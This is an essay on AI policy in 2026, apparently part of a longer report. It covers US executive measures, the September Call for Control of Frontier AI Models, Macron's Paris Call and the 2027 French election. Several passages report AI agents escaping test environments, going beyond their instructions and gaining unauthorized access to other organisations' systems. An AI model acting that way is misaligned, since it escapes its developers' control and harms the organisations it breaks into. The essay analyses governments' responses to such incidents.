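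The push for speed continued throughout. The December order against state AI laws remained in place, and Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on Sacks's work in the White House, including the effort to override those laws. On 29 September, the White House announced an order on what it called "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise cooperation with the industry over regulation.

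That accord may nevertheless bring the government closer to the concerns of safety researchers. On 3 December, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and company executives set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). Outside audits could cover more than hacking. But the accord is not binding, and the companies made it after a summer of incidents involving their own agents had given them reasons to seek public trust.

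In 2026, the United States did more to guard against AI's risks without greatly reducing its promotion of AI. France made a similar change that November through a voluntary declaration. The American measures were more forceful than France's but narrower, and they depended on the judgement of a few officials who could reverse them, as Lutnick did in under three weeks.

### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

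Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and plan many bills on AI and data centres after taking control in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts this with the outgoing Republican Congress, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so a strong law on frontier models would need either his consent or many Republican votes. The 99–1 vote on state laws suggests that some of those votes exist, though leaving the states alone is easier to agree on than a federal licensing system.

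Congress can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new session and to keep any voluntary commitments consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. Committees could demand the secret access framework, ask why Lutnick acted against Anthropic, and question the companies about their promises. Making this information public would by itself change a system in which developers must guess what the government will tolerate.

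Conner wants Congress to replace the improvised controls with a statute. Under his proposal, a president could temporarily restrict a dangerous model but would have to disclose the decision. Companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. Anthropic has asked for something similar, and members of Congress have introduced two bills that address parts of the problem, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Such a law would limit Trump's discretion but give later presidents firmer authority to delay a release.

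Democrats may focus on data centres, electricity bills and jobs, which worry more voters than loss of control over AI does. Congress could pass several AI laws on those subjects while leaving frontier models to the executive branch.

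## Can AI incidents turn an innovation-first government towards safety?

American officials changed policy within weeks of learning what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. France changed later in 2026. President Emmanuel Macron had used the 2025 Paris summit to attract investors, but in November 2026 he hosted talks on keeping AI under control. France still had a single challenger firm, much the same institutions and few safety advocates. None of these factors explains the change, but the AI incidents of 2026 might.

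### How a shock opens a window

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how events change policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Ministers notice some problems and neglect others, and elections change who is willing to act. Occasionally a crisis or a new government brings together a problem, a prepared proposal and the political will to act, and the proposal can then become policy. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. It tends to close quickly, because people lose interest or see the drawbacks of acting.

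Germany's nuclear policy shows how an accident can turn a government towards safety. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in late 2010. In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and within months Merkel's coalition had shut eight reactors and set 2022 as the date for closing the rest. German reactors were no more dangerous than before the tsunami. An earlier government had passed a similar phase-out in 2002, so most of the plan already existed. France kept its reactors running after Fukushima, so governments can respond differently to the same accident.

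The theory is easy to apply too loosely, because after almost any change of policy someone can find a recent shock and an old proposal that resembles the result. The case that incidents changed French policy is strong only if most of the following are true:

- The government changed its position after the incidents, and had shown little interest before.
- Other people had already worked out the measures it adopted.
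- Those measures deal with what went wrong.
- Officials give the incidents as their reason, and accept some cost in acting on them.
- Other governments that saw the same incidents moved in the same direction, or had a clear reason not to.

### What officials had seen

Officials reacted to two kinds of event in 2026. Mythos showed in April that a model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Between July and September, AI agents from leading American companies left their test environments or went beyond their instructions, and got into other organisations' computers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement signed by leaders, described these incidents as systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

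In 2024, the French government's committee on generative AI answered warnings about human extinction by calling such prospects hypothetical. The incidents did little damage, but they weakened that argument. An agent that escapes from a test is far from threatening humanity, but it is a real case of developers temporarily losing control of a model. One of the victims, Hugging Face, also has French founders. France did not have early access to Mythos, so its officials had to worry about attacks from a kind of model they could not examine.

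The incidents also allowed people to support safety measures without changing their minds about catastrophic risk. An official who agrees with Yann LeCun that bad design caused the July break-in can still want companies to report such failures and outsiders to check the next design.

A cyberattack also alarmed the French government that autumn. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that France accused Iran of a cyberattack in October on the refrigeration systems of about 700 shops, which spoiled food and started fires. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. Nothing in the accusation suggests that the attackers used AI. But after such an attack, ministers would have listened more closely to a warning about models that make hacking easier, so it is harder to credit the AI incidents alone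 for the government's turn towards safety.

The timing also makes the cause of the change unclear. France had already made an international consensus on AI safety one of its aims for the G7 by May, two months before the first break-in. That was after Mythos, so the model's hacking abilities could have started the change and the July incidents sped it up.

### The Call of September

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland led the publication of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its signatories had a request for each of three groups:

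1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

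Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Eleven were European countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

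Germany's signature is the most striking because in November 2023 its government had joined France and Italy in asking for self-regulation instead of binding rules for AI models. Less than three years later, a different chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for compulsory tests. This fits the idea that incidents can move a government that had favoured its own AI companies towards safety, though Merz risked little by signing because the Call isn't binding.

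The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Most of them have large AI developers or hope to, as the AI-race explanation would predict. But Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed, even though they also have companies trying to compete with the leading AI developers.

France's absence was conspicuous because so many of its neighbours had signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that not signing does not necessarily mean opposing the principle, and reports that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, had not commented. The list stayed open, so France could join later. French ministers probably did not object to the idea of a new international institution, because their own committee had proposed one in 2024. Mandatory testing before release was harder for them to accept, since it would apply to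 Mistral. Alternatively, Macron may have preferred to host his own initiative.

On 23 September, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. Unlike a summit, the Council can in theory bind every UN member through its resolutions. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and none of them had signed the Call when it came out two days earlier. Donald Trump had just rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly. The meeting put AI on the Council's agenda, but a binding rule would need the consent of the United States and China, the two countries that lead the industry.

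### The Paris Call of 9 November

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. They discussed a text with three sets of commitments, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full.

On evaluation, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

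The commitments on responsibility fall mostly on developers. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders.

The signatories also commit to sharing information and early warnings. They favour rapid alerts and common categories for serious incidents, including what they call AI control incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation.

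Some of these measures closely match the events of the summer, which supports the view that the incidents shaped the text. A shutdown mechanism for internal use, for example, would help when an agent breaks out during a test, before the developer has released it. The EU AI Act is weakest at this stage because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The leaders' statement at the February 2025 summit had no comparable commitment.

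Most of the measures were also old. The signatories say they are building on the G7's 2023 effort to set a code of conduct for AI developers (the Hiroshima process), the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, a G7 meeting in Evian, and the September Call. As Kingdon's theory predicts, Macron's officials responded to the break-ins with a safety policy that others had already spent three years writing.

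| | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Norway and Finland | France |
| States at launch | 20, and the president of the European Commission | Six in the first reports, nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies | None | Nine or ten |
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation | Independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
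| Incidents | Shared reporting | Rapid alerts, common categories and protection for whistleblowers |
| Shutdown | No commitment | Mechanisms for operations within the developer's control |
| International body | States should explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring "a cooperation mechanism" |
| Notable absentees | United States, China, India, Japan, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta |

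France's text is weaker on testing, the measure most likely to delay a release, than the one France did not sign in September. Its advantage is that companies signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. These companies would have been less likely to sign a demand for compulsory tests, so the softer wording was probably needed to get their signatures.

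Even so, Google and Meta, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, stayed out. Google does not seem to object to voluntary promises in general. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in accepting the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible AI followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit.

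The only governments to sign in Paris at first were France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September Call. Germany, Spain and 13 other countries from the September launch were not on the first list. Macron had joined an existing coalition but had not persuaded most of its members to sign his text that day.

### Did Britain and France exchange roles?

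In the first reports, France and Britain seemed to have switched positions on safety. In February 2025, Britain had refused to sign a French statement with little about safety in it. Now France was hosting a safety declaration, and Britain, which founded the summits, was again not among the signatories.

But Britain may well have signed. The Canadian list has six states and a note that it "is being updated". The Dutch government published its version the next morning with nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The wording also suggests that the Dutch version is later, because its passage on urgent goals includes the word "verification", as does the text on the Élysée website, but not the Canadian version. However, the Dutch list isn't a simple update, since it lacks Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of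 10 November.

The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention signing anything, but this is weak evidence of a refusal because officials posted the readout more than two hours before the Élysée published the declaration. In the readout, Andy Burnham thanks Macron for his work on international cooperation, asks governments to be clear-eyed about the risks, and offers the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. If he had just declined to sign, he would probably have given a reason, as Keir Starmer's office did in 2025.

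The reasons Starmer's office gave for not signing would also have been hard to reuse. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports the office's objections that the communique was vague about global governance and did not address the harder security questions. The Paris Call deals directly with cyberattacks and weapons, and is more specific about what developers should do. If Burnham did hold back on the day, it was most likely to keep his own G20 plan at the centre of the negotiations.

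Either way, France moved towards a position that Britain had held since 2023 and did not give up, so the two countries did not swap roles. Three weeks after the Paris meeting, Burnham warned Parliament about human control over AI in stronger terms than Macron had used.

### A change of belief or of diplomacy?

Macron's public language did change. On the day of the meeting, he wrote that AI was advancing very quickly and that "as we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security". He was referring to past events, as one would expect if the incidents had influenced him. In a video message a few days later, he warned that people could lose control of AI and argued that AI should be checked the way toys are (Бережная, 2026, *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*, in the Ukrainian magazine Focus). At his summit 21 months earlier, speakers had called existential risk science fiction.

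Regulating AI like toys would mean stricter rules than AI companies in the EU face now. A toy has to meet European safety rules before a shop can sell it, whereas these companies can release a model without anyone's approval. But makers can certify most toys themselves if they follow the official standards, so similar rules for AI might still let developers certify their own systems.

In the same message, Macron praised Mistral as one of the few companies in the world working on frontier models, and said that besides the Americans and the Chinese there were really only France and Canada. Mistral had not trained a frontier model by July under the stricter definition that Schwab and colleagues use. The Paris meeting helped Macron make his case for the company by putting its name beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic on a document about frontier models. His emphasis on France's place in the AI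 race may suggest that he had not become deeply afraid of the technology.

Mistral's signature proves little about its beliefs, and Arthur Mensch could sign without withdrawing his charge that talk of extreme risk is a distraction. The company had made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024, and it had already signed the EU's code of practice, which covers many of the same risks. The text also suits a company that publishes its models. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". They promise to shut down only operations within their control, which excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

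CeSIA, the French AI safety group, fairly complained that the Call lacks teeth. Nobody checks whether companies keep their promises or can fine them for breaking them, and the signatories did not agree on what level of risk would be too high. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to set such limits for themselves. Phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices" also weaken the Paris text, because a reluctant developer could use them to refuse almost any evaluator. CeSIA was not on the first list of civil society supporters, which included SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

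A stricter text might have had no company support, and a weak declaration can lead to a stronger law. Bengio, who criticised the 2025 summit for neglecting the science, evidently thought the Call worth supporting. But the Call is weak evidence of what France believes, because its commitments require very little of France. Mistral already has similar duties under the AI Act. The declaration includes no promise of new French state money for testing, and in early December Macron was urging Europe to invest faster in AI.

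France also had its own reasons to want the new arrangements. It has little early access to the leading American models, and the commitments to disclose risks, publish test results and share warnings would give its officials information they lack. Having that information would serve technological sovereignty even if a catastrophe were unlikely. Hosting the meeting also restored some of the influence over AI diplomacy that Macron had risked losing when more than 20 governments backed a Norwegian and Finnish text without him.

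The September Call is the best evidence that the July break-ins did not suddenly convince Macron that AI could soon escape human control. He had two months after the break-ins to prepare for the Call, but he did not sign it on the first day. His own Call came seven weeks later, with weaker language on testing and France as chair.

Diplomacy is only part of the explanation, however. France could have sought attention with another meeting on innovation or jobs, as it had in 2025. Macron instead chose safety, which he had played down that year, and mentioned loss of control in writing, which critics can quote if France later resists a safety measure. He was also hearing from a wider range of experts. When EU leaders held a special meeting on AI in Dublin in November, they heard from both Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. In 2023, the French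 government's committee had included Mensch and LeCun but nobody with Hinton's views.

Macron therefore probably revised his view of how soon AI could do serious damage, especially through hacking, but there is little sign that he changed his mind about what France should do with the technology. Decisions that required France to give something up would be better evidence of such a change. Examples include a separate budget for INESIA, the national evaluation institute, or French support for the European Commission if it ordered Mistral to hold back a model.

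### The 2027 election

Macron may not be in office to make those decisions. The French constitution bars him from a third consecutive term, and the first round of the election to replace him is in April 2027. France's new position depends heavily on his initiative, and in Kingdon's account, a change of government can close a policy window as easily as open one.

Five presidential candidates debated AI at the Grand Palais in Paris on 4 December: Gabriel Attal, Raphaël Glucksmann, Marine Le Pen, Édouard Philippe and Bruno Retailleau (AgoraVox, *Comment réglementer l'IA ?*, 2026). They spoke at Adopt AI, a summit about getting organisations to use the technology. All five wanted France to embrace AI through "sovereign" products, but they disagreed about whether to tax it and about the EU's digital rules (Loupia, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, 2026). They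 broadly agreed on preparing the country for economic and social upheaval (Euronews, *France's AI crossroads*, 2026). They also argued about public-sector jobs, with Philippe wanting to reorganise the civil service and Glucksmann warning against cutting posts (RTL, *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

These disagreements concern money, work and independence. They would have made sense in 2018, when Macron launched his first AI strategy, and a candidate could take any side in them without having a view on loss of control over AI. Of these, the dispute over EU rules matters most for catastrophic risk, because nearly all the binding duties on French developers come from the EU. A president hostile to those rules could press for weaker ones on grounds of sovereignty and still keep France's signature on the Paris Call.

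French parties showed a similar pattern when they debated AI in Marseille in September. Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer* describes wide agreement that AI is an opportunity with risks, and that France must invest in it and train people to use it. The left wanted more regulation, while the right wanted to leave entrepreneurs free to work. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed an international scientific body for AI like the one for climate science. Governments had already commissioned something similar at Bletchley, but Macron's summit largely ignored the first full report that came out of it.

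Another break-in by an AI agent during the presidential campaign could also bring loss of control into a debate that has so far been mostly about jobs and sovereignty. If no such incident happens over the winter, the candidates will have little reason to raise the issue.
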